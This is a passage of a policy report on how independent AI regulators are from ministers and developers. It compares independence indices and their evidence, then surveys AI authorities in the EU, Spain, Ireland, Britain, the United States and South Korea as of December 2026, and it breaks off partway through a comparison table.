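Rules that cover only the regulator's staff miss people who influence policy elsewhere in government. Dean Ball advised the White House on AI for much of 2025, moved to a think tank and joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). A cooling-off rule for a licensing body should also cover ministers' advisers who worked on the body's cases or budget.

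### Depending on a developer for access

A regulator can have secure funding and strict rules on staff moving to and from industry and still depend on developers for access to their models. The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power and does not receive information about how companies train their leading models. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. In September the institute did not get to test a later version, Mythos 5.1, before release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to that version, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

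Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This doesn't suggest that the companies were punishing the institute for criticism. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and kept getting access to many of them.

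Relying on developers for voluntary access to their models can distort a regulator's judgement. Suppose testers find a serious flaw, and the developer hints that it will withhold its next three models if they publish the finding. Even a director who cares only about safety might keep quiet, because examining those three models could prevent more harm than publishing one finding. But the developer would learn that the threat works and could use it again.

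Free computing power and research partnerships create similar problems. For example, the AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and also tests Google's models. The institute may learn things from joint research that it could not learn from outside, but both sides then have something to lose if a test result damages the relationship. A regulator could keep the people who run joint projects with a company separate from those who test its models.

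A licensing body can avoid most of its dependence on developers if the law makes access to models a condition of a licence. It should also pay for its own computing power, use at least two suppliers, and be able to run its essential tests without any developer's tools. A legal right to access is harder to enforce against a foreign company. If Britain required access before release and the American government told a developer to refuse, the developer might not sell the model in Britain. Ministers would then have to waive the test or do without the model.

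## Measuring independence and testing whether it works

Legislatures can combine terms of office, dismissal rules and funding sources in thousands of ways. To compare regulators, researchers score each one's legal rules on an index of formal independence. They can then check whether regulators with high scores resist ministers in practice and whether they make better decisions.

### How an index turns a statute into a number

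The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built an index that many later researchers have used or adapted. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, sorted 21 questions into five groups:

- the head of the agency (six questions)
- the members of its board (the same six questions)
- relations with government and parliament (four questions)
- finance and internal organisation (four questions)
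- regulatory powers (one question)

Each answer scores between 0 (least independent) and 1 (most independent). For example, a term of over eight years scores 1.00, a five-year term 0.60 and no fixed term 0. The researcher averages the answers within each group, then averages the five groups. Gilardi conceded that any way of combining them is arbitrary and gave the groups equal weight because that was simplest. As a result, the single question about powers counts as much as all six questions about the agency's head combined.

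Some of the scores look odd. Britain's Medicines Control Agency scored 0.70 even though it worked under the health minister, while the Financial Services Authority, a separate body with its own board, scored only 0.56.

### Scoring two imagined AI regulators

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) extends the index to 106 regulators in 17 countries and provides a coding table that anyone can apply to a new design. The table below shows how two imagined bodies score under that coding: an AI unit inside a technology ministry, whose director the minister can dismiss at will, and a statutory AI board with fixed terms and fee income.

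| Question | AI unit in a ministry | Statutory AI board |
|---|---|---|
| **Head** | | |
| Term of office | Not fixed: 0 | Five years: 0.60 |
| Who appoints | One minister: 0 | The board: 1.00 |
| Dismissal | At the minister's discretion: 0 | Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 |
| Other government posts | No rule: 0 | Forbidden: 1.00 |
| Reappointment | No limit: 0 | Once: 0.50 |
| Legal requirement to be independent | No: 0 | Yes: 1.00 |
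| **Board members** | | |
| Term of office | No board: 0 | Seven years: 0.80 |
| Who appoints | No board: 0 | Government and parliament together: 0.75 |
| Dismissal | No board: 0 | Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 |
| Other government posts | No board: 0 | Forbidden: 1.00 |
| Reappointment | No board: 0 | Never: 1.00 |
| Legal requirement to be independent | No board: 0 | Yes: 1.00 |
| **Relations with politicians** | | |
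| Independence stated in law | No: 0 | Yes: 1.00 |
| Duties to the government | Fully accountable: 0 | Annual report for information: 0.67 |
| Duties to parliament | None, since the minister answers there: 1.00 | Annual report for information: 0.67 |
| Who can overturn decisions, apart from a court | The minister, unconditionally: 0 | The government, under set conditions: 0.33 |
| **Finance and organisation** | | |
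| Source of money | Government: 0 | Industry fees: 1.00 |
| Who controls the budget | Government: 0 | Public auditor: 0.67 |
| Who decides internal organisation | Government: 0 | The regulator: 1.00 |
| Who decides staff policy | Government: 0 | The regulator: 1.00 |
| **Powers** | | |
| Who regulates the field | The unit and the government: 0.25 | The board and another independent authority: 0.75 |

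The next step is to average each group and then the groups:

| Group | AI unit in a ministry | Statutory AI board |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 ÷ 6 = 0 | 4.77 ÷ 6 = 0.795 |
| Board members | 0 | 5.22 ÷ 6 = 0.870 |
| Relations with politicians | 1.00 ÷ 4 = 0.250 | 2.67 ÷ 4 = 0.668 |
| Finance and organisation | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 | 3.67 ÷ 4 = 0.918 |
| Powers | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| **Final score** | 0.50 ÷ 5 = **0.10** | 4.00 ÷ 5 = **0.80** |

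The highest score among Gilardi's 106 regulators was 0.83, so the imagined board would be one of the best protected in Western Europe. A typical regulator's head has less protection. In Hanretty and Koop's worldwide survey, the most common arrangement was a five-year term, renewable more than once, with appointment by a minister and dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. With the usual ban on other public posts and a legal requirement of independence, that head would score 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the head of the imagined board.

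The coding table has no code for a regulator without a board. Leaving out the group of board questions, instead of scoring it 0, would raise the ministry unit from 0.10 to 0.125. Gilardi gave 0 to every ministry that regulated an industry directly, which was about a fifth of his cases. The unit's only full mark is also misleading. It scores 1.00 for having no obligations to parliament, but it has none because the minister controls it.

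### How much the weights matter

The gap between the two bodies is 0.70 when all five groups have equal weight. If one group made up half of the total and the other four shared the rest equally, the gap would range from 0.59 (if relations with politicians had the most weight) to 0.78 (if finance did). The board stays far ahead because it scores higher in every group.

Weights matter more when a legislature is choosing between similar designs. Suppose a court ruling lets the president dismiss the board's members and its chief executive at will. The scores for the two dismissal questions fall from 0.67 to 0, and the final score falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If the dismissal rules stay in place but the legislature replaces industry fees with a government grant, the final score falls to 0.75. By this measure, losing the fees is slightly worse than losing all protection against dismissal.

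That is hard to believe after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since a fixed term does not protect someone the president can fire at will. Averaging treats each safeguard as if it worked independently of the others. A researcher could instead cap the scores of the head's group and the board members' group at each group's score on dismissal. The statutory board would then start at 0.74 and fall to 0.47 if its members lost their protection from dismissal, which seems closer to the truth.

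### Devices that the index leaves out

Several of the safeguards most relevant to an AI regulator have no effect on Gilardi's score:

| Device | How the index treats it | Question that would record it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chair and chief executive | Not recorded, though a chief executive whom the board appoints scores 1.00 on appointment | Can one person hold both posts? |
| Industry seats | Not recorded | How many voting members may regulated companies employ or nominate? |
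| Staggered terms | Not recorded | How many seats can one government fill in four years? |
| Cooling-off period | Not recorded | How long must members wait before working for the industry? |
| Dependence on one payer | Fees score 1.00 even if one company pays most of them | What share of the budget comes from the largest payer? |
| Access to models | Not recorded | Can the regulator test a model without the developer's consent? |

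The question about other posts covers only posts in government. A board could therefore have a developer's employee as a voting member without losing a point, as long as the statute still required members to be independent.

### Other indices

Gilardi adapted his method from an index of central bank independence that the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published in 1992. The index has 16 questions about a central bank's governor, powers relative to the government, objectives and lending limits. Eight are about lending, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can push up inflation. AI regulators have no equivalent to this lending. Hanretty and Koop write in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that the three economists chose the weights that seemed "most plausible" to them.

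Hanretty and Koop wanted to replace such judgements with weights estimated from data. They used a method from educational testing that treats regulators as pupils and legal safeguards as exam questions. In simplified form:

*x* = *α* + *βθ* + error

Here *θ* is the regulator's formal independence, which nobody observes directly, and *x* is its underlying tendency to score well on one question. The parameter *α* measures how easy the question is, and *β* measures how closely the answers track independence, so questions with a higher *β* get more weight. The method also estimates the distance between answers, so a move from a five-year to a six-year term can count for more or less than a move from four years to five.

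When Hanretty and Koop applied the method to 175 regulators, four of Gilardi's questions did not fit. The answers on who appoints the head, who appoints the board and what the regulator must report to parliament were either unrelated to the other safeguards or related to them in the opposite direction from the one expected. Regulators with more duties to parliament tended to have more independence, not less. The fourth question was about powers, and its poor fit supports Hanretty and Koop's argument that a regulator can have narrow powers and still use them independently.

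These weights show how well each rule predicts the rest of the statute, not how much protection it gives. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) gives a ban on the head holding other public posts a weight of 1.52, rules on dismissing the head 0.58 and the source of funding only 0.13. A legislature should not conclude from the last figure that funding hardly matters.

The OECD's scores for independence and accountability, mentioned earlier, are part of a wider set of indicators. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire et al., 2025) surveys 149 regulators in 42 countries and assesses their scope of action separately from their independence and accountability, which avoids confusing a regulator's powers with its independence. All 149 are economic regulators, so the indicators offer no direct comparison for a body that licenses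 dangerous products.

### Does legal protection work in practice?

De facto independence is much harder to score because researchers cannot read it in a statute. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The regulator's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players in the country all mattered. Veto players are the parties or institutions that must agree before a government can change policy.

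Using the same 16 regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, fitted a line to the two scores:

de facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

Taken literally, the estimate implies that the 0.70 gap between the two imagined AI bodies would produce a gap of 0.26 in practice. But formal independence explains only 5 per cent of the variation, and the slope has a standard error of 0.43. The data are therefore compatible with any slope from about −0.6 to 1.3, a range that includes no effect and an effect larger than one for one. Sixteen cases are too few to settle the question, but they do show that a regulator's independence in practice can differ greatly from what its statute suggests. Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its legal rules suggested, while the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but little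 independence in practice.

Hanretty and Koop used a larger sample of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives and combined two signs of political control: how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government, and how quickly chief executives turned over overall. After the Greek election of March 2004, for example, the new government replaced the entire board of the securities regulator.

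They found that regulators with more legal protection had more actual independence by this measure, after adjusting for the rule of law and the number of veto players. Raising legal protection by one standard deviation, a typical difference between regulators, raised actual independence by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. An improvement of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect.

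The result depends heavily on those adjustments, because the raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. A plausible reason is that two patterns offset each other in a simple comparison. Gilardi found that countries with many veto players give their regulators less formal independence, while Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in such countries have more independence in practice. The result also weakened when Hanretty and Koop counted changes within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, and the effect of formal independence then narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance.

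Turnover is also an imperfect sign of interference. Long legal terms reduce turnover even if chief executives obey the minister. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 chief executives who had served for at least 12 years and found no sign of obedience, but they could not check every chief executive as closely. Governments also often fill regulators with party allies where legal protection is strongest, and they have no need to replace those allies.

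A legislature can still expect a moderate gain in independence from rewriting a regulator's statute, which it can do in a year, while a country's respect for the law takes longer to change. Hanretty and Koop calculated that the Greek securities regulator would match its German counterpart only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and also gave the regulator the third-highest level of legal protection in their sample.

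### Does independence lead to better results?

Economists have studied this question longest in central banking. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 industrial countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, but no clear difference in growth or unemployment. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that legal independence was linked to low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was more closely linked to the turnover of governors. This fits the finding that statutes work best where governments usually obey the law. Hanretty and Koop call the research on outcomes inconclusive. Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation could produce both central bank independence and low inflation.

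In telecommunications, Edwards and Waverman (2006) studied the charges that new companies in 15 European Union countries paid to connect to the established operator's network. These charges were higher where the state owned more of that operator, but less so where the regulator was more independent. This result is useful for AI because a government may also have a stake in a national champion. However, their independence index also scored regulators higher for having more power over connection disputes. As Hanretty and Koop point out, a study that mixes independence with powers cannot show whether independence or adequate powers made the difference.

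LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the formal independence of European competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation, even after adjustments for many economic and institutional differences. This is limited evidence against independence, because a competition authority has little influence on a country's overall price level. The article also notes that independence in practice might matter even if legal independence does not.

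After scoring the independence of 106 regulators, Gilardi asked whether such agencies affected policy and answered that "we do not know, and we should be worried about that". Later research has partly answered the question for prices and investment, but much less so for safety.

### Why countries with good regulators may have been safe anyway

Countries do not adopt independent regulators at random. Suppose 16 countries license frontier AI. Eight have strong courts and a free press, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI accident over a decade. The other eight each have a 30 per cent chance. The type of regulator does not affect the risk, but six of the first eight choose an independent one, compared with two of the other eight.

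The average risk in countries with independent regulators is then (6 × 10 + 2 × 30) ÷ 8 = 15 per cent. In the others it is (2 × 10 + 6 × 30) ÷ 8 = 25 per cent. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that independence cuts the risk by two-fifths, even though it has no effect on the risk.

Adjusting for institutional quality helps only if researchers can measure it well. The direction of the bias can also differ between kinds of agency. Gilardi (2007) found that veto players and political uncertainty were related to independence in opposite ways for central banks and regulators. Success in central banking is therefore a poor basis for predictions about AI regulators.

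Statutes also change after regulators come into conflict with politicians. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) describes how politicians in such conflicts have sometimes revised or reversed the original grant of independence. If governments weaken the regulators that annoy them most, a later survey will record low formal independence at agencies that had been resisting pressure.

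Sudden changes in the law offer a better test. *Slaughter* removed many American commissioners' protection against dismissal at once, while the governors of the Federal Reserve kept theirs. Researchers could compare decisions at the Federal Reserve and the affected agencies before and after the ruling. The comparison would be imperfect because the president had started dismissing commissioners more than a year before the ruling, and the Federal Reserve does different work from the other agencies.

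### Counting disasters that did not happen

New data on inflation and telephone charges come out every month, but catastrophic accidents are so rare that a good safety regulator and a lucky one can have the same record for decades.

Suppose an independent regulator halves a country's yearly chance of a catastrophic AI accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Researchers follow ten countries with such a regulator and ten without for ten years. They should expect one accident in the first group and two in the second, but there is about a 39 per cent chance that the first group will have at least as many accidents as the second by luck. The study would probably fail to detect the regulator's effect, even though halving the risk would be extremely valuable.

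AI makes the comparison harder still, because people can use a model outside the country that licensed it. If a model approved in one country causes an accident in another, it is unclear which country's regulator the accident should count against in the data.

Researchers could instead measure things that happen more often than catastrophes. The drug-review study described earlier used safety withdrawals, which are more common than disasters but still rare. For an AI regulator, researchers could record how often managers overrule staff who recommend refusal, how long the regulator takes to act on a serious flaw, and how often a second team of testers finds something that the first missed. These measures can also mislead. For example, managers might seldom overrule staff because the staff have learned to recommend what the board wants. But unlike the number of catastrophes, these measures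 would produce enough data within a few years to compare one design with another.

### Independence from companies

Most of the indices measure independence from politicians. Hanretty and Koop say theirs does, and Gilardi's follows the same logic when it gives higher scores to regulators funded by industry fees, since they need less money from the treasury. The US Office of Thrift Supervision would have received the top score on that question, even though it courted the banks that funded it.

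A regulator that scores high on independence from politicians could even be captured by its industry. Maggetti had expected regulators to be less independent of politicians in countries where companies and government work closely together, but he found them more independent. One possible explanation is that a regulator's dependence on its industry helps it resist ministers. Hanretty and Koop therefore predicted more independence from politicians in such countries, but they found no clear link in their larger sample, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

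Maggetti, unusually, scored independence from industry separately. His measure covers how often people move between the regulator and the companies it regulates, how often the two sides are in contact, whether the regulator has enough money and a suitable organisation, what other professional work its board members do, and how much outsiders influence its rules. Measuring most of this requires interviews and career records, which is probably why he covered only 16 regulators. An AI regulator could make this much easier by publishing records of its meetings with developers, its members' outside work and its senior staff's later jobs.

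## The AI authorities that already exist

By December 2026 several governments had created bodies to oversee AI, but few could stop a developer from releasing a model. The European Commission can do so under the EU's AI Act. The US government did so in June 2026 with export controls, although no federal AI law gives it that power. Neither the Commission nor the US government leaves the decision to an independent board.

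### The European Commission as a regulator

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, from AI systems built for a particular use, such as sorting job applications. National authorities supervise most of these systems, but only the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models. It does this through its AI Office, which it set up in January 2024 inside one of its departments. The office has no board or legal personality of its own, and its director is a Commission official.

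Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared giving such work to the Commission, to a separate agency at arm's length from it, or to a combination of the two. They preferred the combination, which they thought would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other options. The EU chose the Commission for general-purpose models.

The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which limits the influence of national ministers. But the Commission has aims besides safety. It funds AI research, wants Europe to have its own AI industry, and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A commissioner close to a tariff agreement would have a reason to postpone an unwelcome decision about an American model, and the AI Office has no legal power to force the decision. The European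 Parliament can dismiss the commissioners only as a group, by a two-thirds vote, and is unlikely to do so over one model.

Developers do not need permission to release a model in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against attackers and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply this classification to a model trained with less computation. Developers can contest the classification, and Novelli and colleagues warn that wealthy developers could use the procedure to delay the stricter rules.

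The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began in August 2026. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can therefore block a model, but will usually do so after release, when it may be too late to contain one whose weights anyone can download.

Two other bodies advise the Commission. The European AI Board consists of one representative from each member state and helps the Commission and national authorities apply the Act consistently. Despite its name, it does not govern the AI Office. It was due to have an elected head from early 2026 instead of one who changed every six months, according to MLex's *EU AI regulators' body set to change leadership structure to elected head*. An elected head might give the board more continuity.

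The Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. If they think a model poses a systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then choose whether to investigate, and the Act does not require it to publish the alert.

### What Article 70 requires of national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that check high-risk AI systems before sale. A market surveillance authority investigates systems already on the market and can have unsafe ones withdrawn. Member states can create new bodies or use existing ones, and must give them enough money, equipment and permanent staff who understand AI.

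These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". EU data protection law sets a higher standard, "complete independence", and the EU's Court of Justice has explained what that means in cases against Germany, Austria and, later, Hungary.

In Germany, the governments of the federal states could review decisions by the authorities that supervised companies' use of personal data. Germany argued that these authorities only had to be independent of the companies. In 2010 the EU Court of Justice disagreed in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) and held that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the EU requirement of independence. It reasoned that a government might have contracts with a company, want access to its data or want to protect a large local employer. All three could apply to a government dealing with an AI developer.

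Germany also argued that democracy required ministers to control the authorities. The Court replied that a parliament can appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and make it report, without letting ministers review its decisions.

In 2012 the Court ruled against Austria in *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10), although Austrian law forbade anyone to give instructions to members of the country's data protection commission. The Court objected that the commission's managing member was a federal official with a superior in the government, that its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and that the chancellor had an unlimited right to information about its work. Having a superior in the government created the risk of "prior compliance" that the Court also saw in Hungary.

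The Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 70. A government defending a ministry-run authority could point out that the article omits the word "complete" and that its stated purpose is to keep the authorities objective. It could add that the AI Act expressly forbids members of the scientific panel to seek or take instructions, but has no such ban for national authorities. A challenger would reply that an authority cannot act "independently" if a minister can tell it what to decide. The government probably has the better argument about ministry ties in general, but the challenger probably has the better one about orders in a particular case.

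The Act sets a higher standard for some sensitive uses, including AI for border control and the courts. The authorities that supervise those systems must meet the conditions that apply to data protection authorities.

### Spain's agency and its secretary of state

Spain was early to create a dedicated AI supervisor, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). It is legally separate, but the government runs its board. Its statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023), automatically makes the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI its chair, a political post in the ministry that promotes AI.

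The governing council has nine voting members:

- the secretary of state, as chair
- four officials from the same ministry
- one official each from the finance and industry ministries
- the agency's director
- one outside expert, whom two advisory bodies propose

The minister formally appoints every member except the chair. The parent ministry has five of the nine votes. A valid meeting requires only the chair and half of the other eight members, so the ministry's five members could meet and make decisions without the other four.

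The director manages the agency full-time but reports to the chair and must follow the ministry's guidelines. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the chair's proposal, and the statute lists no grounds for dismissal. The council voted unanimously for the chair's candidate, Alberto Gago, to serve as director from January 2026. María González Veracruz, the secretary of state who chaired the council, signed the notice in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026).

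Spain has thus separated the posts of chair and chief executive without getting the benefit described earlier, because a minister who wants to influence a case can do so through either one. No clause bars serving politicians from the council. The director has some protection against industry influence, since he or she may not hold another job and falls under Spain's law on senior officials, which restricts their work for affected companies for two years after they leave office.

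The statute provides for the agency's "technical independence" and full autonomy in its work. But AESIA is closer to its ministry than Austria's commission was to the chancellery, and it would almost certainly fail the test of complete independence. A pending Spanish bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), avoids that problem in sensitive areas by assigning AI for border control to the data protection agency and AI for the courts to the judges' governing council. Its explanatory text cites the special independence that EU law requires in these fields.

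The bill makes AESIA responsible for most of the remaining systems and lets it impose penalties. The notifying authority for many high-risk systems would be a directorate under the same secretary of state who chairs AESIA. The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). A dossier by the Congreso de los Diputados shows that a parliamentary committee was considering it in August.

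AESIA also has to promote the industry it regulates, because its legal tasks include stimulating the market for innovative AI. In October 2026 Gago told a business club that regulation should be a competitive advantage and not a barrier, according to Europa Press' *AESIA reafirma su compromiso*. This work has value because small companies need advice on complicated rules, but it makes AESIA both regulator and promoter, as the Atomic Energy Commission was. This double role matters less for frontier models, because Spain leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission.

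### Ireland's office and its board

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, gave the country's AI office much more protection on paper in the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 21 July. Nine days later, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) announced the office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, previously a senior manager at the doctors' regulator. The department expected the office to open by 2 August and promised further legislation in the autumn, partly because the EU had amended the AI Act. The announcement did not name any board members.

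The office is a statutory body whose board has a chair and six other members. The chief executive may attend and speak at meetings but cannot be a member. The board chooses the chief executive with the minister's consent and can dismiss them only for incapacity or misbehaviour, or to keep the office running effectively. The board must give the minister its reasons for a dismissal, and the minister must put them before parliament.

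The office's rules on politicians are among the strictest described here. Members of either house of parliament, the European Parliament or a local council cannot join the board, and a board member who wins one of these seats loses the board post immediately. The same rule covers the chief executive and all staff. But the Act does not disqualify people who work for AI companies. They only have to declare a material interest, leave the meeting and not vote.

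The minister can issue written orders requiring the office to follow government policy on AI, and must show them to parliament. These orders can cover the office's work on promoting AI and informing the public, but not its coordination of other authorities, its support for joint investigations or the process for imposing fines. This division is sensible because a minister has a better claim to direct promotion and public information than investigations.

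The appointment rules are weaker. The minister must normally choose board members from people recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body. But the minister could choose the entire first board, and the first chief executive, without its recommendation. The minister can also reappoint members for a second term without a new selection process.

The Act staggers the first terms only slightly. Three members serve for up to three years, and the chair and the other three for up to four. If everyone serves the maximum, four of the seven seats become vacant at once, and whoever is minister then can fill a majority. The minister can also give a departing member's replacement a new term of up to five years, instead of just the rest of the old one, which could disrupt the staggering further.

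The board needs five members for a quorum. If the minister left the first three vacancies unfilled, the remaining four members could not hold a valid meeting.

The minister can also dismiss board members for cause. Most of the grounds are conventional, but one allows removal when it is "necessary for the effective and efficient performance" of the board's oversight. A minister could apply that to a member who keeps disagreeing with colleagues. The member gets written reasons and at least 30 working days to respond, and the minister must consider the board's views. This is more than President Trump gave Lisa Cook in 2025, but the minister both makes the accusation and decides whether it is true.

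The minister also has influence through funding. The office depends on annual payments, and the minister sets the amount with the public spending minister. Both ministers must also approve its staff numbers and pay. The chief executive is not allowed to criticise the merits of government policy when answering questions from parliamentary committees, so legislators may struggle to find out whether the budget is adequate.

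These protections apply to an office with few powers over companies. According to the law firm William Fry, existing sector regulators investigate and enforce, while the AI office coordinates and advises them. The sector regulators can prohibit or seize unsafe AI products. Ireland has therefore put a fairly independent board in charge of coordination, but whether anyone stops a dangerous product depends on the independence of the sector regulators.

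### The British and American testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI. The institute has no statutory basis or governing board. Ian Hogarth has the title of chair but does not lead a body with legal powers, and the institute's director reports within the department. Civil service rules limit conflicts of interest, but no law protects the institute's leaders from ministers.

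This arrangement let the government create the institute within months in 2023 and recruit quickly. It also lets ministers change its purpose quickly. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus towards security without a vote in Parliament.

The American centre, CAISI, is in a similar position. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The commerce secretary renamed CAISI in June 2025, when it was the AI Safety Institute, and the department can replace its director at will, as it did in 2026. Neither institute can block a model, and turning either into a licensing body would require legislation.

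A testing body does not need as much independence as a licensing body, because others can repeat its tests. But a minister who controls publication can hold back an awkward result, and people outside the department may not know the test was run. A legal duty to publish results after a fixed delay, except for details that would help attackers, would protect against this even if the testers stayed in the ministry.

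CAISI's parent department does have the power to stop a model, through its control of exports. It used that power in June 2026.

### How the White House controlled releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the government. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to develop a classified test to identify the most capable models. Developers of those models could then join a voluntary scheme to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The White House had dropped an earlier version of the order in May because of fears that it would slow innovation, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers.

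Ten days after the order, the government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions four days later, except for organisations outside the United States that wanted to use Mythos.

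Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said that it had planned a wider launch but that officials had asked for a limited one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. The government finished its voluntary framework in early August, reportedly without publishing it.

The government's case rests on national security and speed. If a model can help people break into computer systems and its safeguards do not hold, every day of public access could do damage. A board that needed a week to meet would be too slow to deal with that. The administration also wanted to avoid a permanent approval system, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

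Critics say the Trump administration created a licensing system anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can hardly treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which often opposes Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can decide in secret which models the public may use, without clear authority from Congress. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the action was a security decision or a reprisal.

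The think tank also sees a contradiction with the June order, which stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. That point is weaker, because the clause limits what the order authorises, and the Commerce Department used separate export control powers. The timing supports the claim that OpenAI felt pressure, but OpenAI might also have agreed because it wanted good relations with a large customer.

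The lawyers in the Slaughter and May interview worried that a few officials were making these decisions according to their personalities. They pointed out that Amazon reportedly raised concerns about Mythos with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. A company with a complaint about a model should not need to know which cabinet member is interested.

The emergency halt described earlier, which lapses unless a board confirms it within a few days, could have been just as fast. The board could then have asked whether restricting some functions would be enough, and whether OpenAI's model should be held to the same test as Anthropic's. After *Slaughter*, the president could still have dismissed the board's members, but he would have had to do it publicly.

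Courts provide less protection here than in most regulatory cases. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whichever power a president uses, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the restriction. These changes would address the problem more directly than creating a board but leaving the export control route open.

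### The Super Intelligence Force and New York's office

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the term he had recently ordered the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others and report on AI's risks and opportunities.

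The force coordinates policy and has no announced power to approve or block models. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The president can dismiss all four leaders from their other jobs. The FTC chair's position is the most awkward, because his agency is among those investigating alleged harms from AI. Before *Slaughter*, he could have refused a presidential request and kept his seat on the commission.

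New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will oversee large frontier developers' safety disclosures and report publicly each year. The department has experienced investigators and no mission to build an AI industry, but it is run by a single superintendent, whom the governor nominates and the state senate confirms.

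The office cannot refuse a licence. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. The state can now seek fines if developers break the transparency and reporting rules.

### South Korea's presidential committee

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the country's elected president chairs the national AI committee, which decides national AI strategy, and the science ministry enforces the law. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

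Presidential control may be useful for a strategy, because a president can make rival ministries cooperate. It would be dangerous for licensing, because the same politician would oversee both promoting AI and enforcing the rules.

### The authorities compared, December 2026

| Body | Legal form and parent | Leader | Board | Who is barred | Removal of leaders | Can it block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
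| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | A director who is a Commission official | None | Commissioners may not hold other jobs, and staff rules cover officials | The Commission can move the director | Yes, the Commission can require withdrawal |
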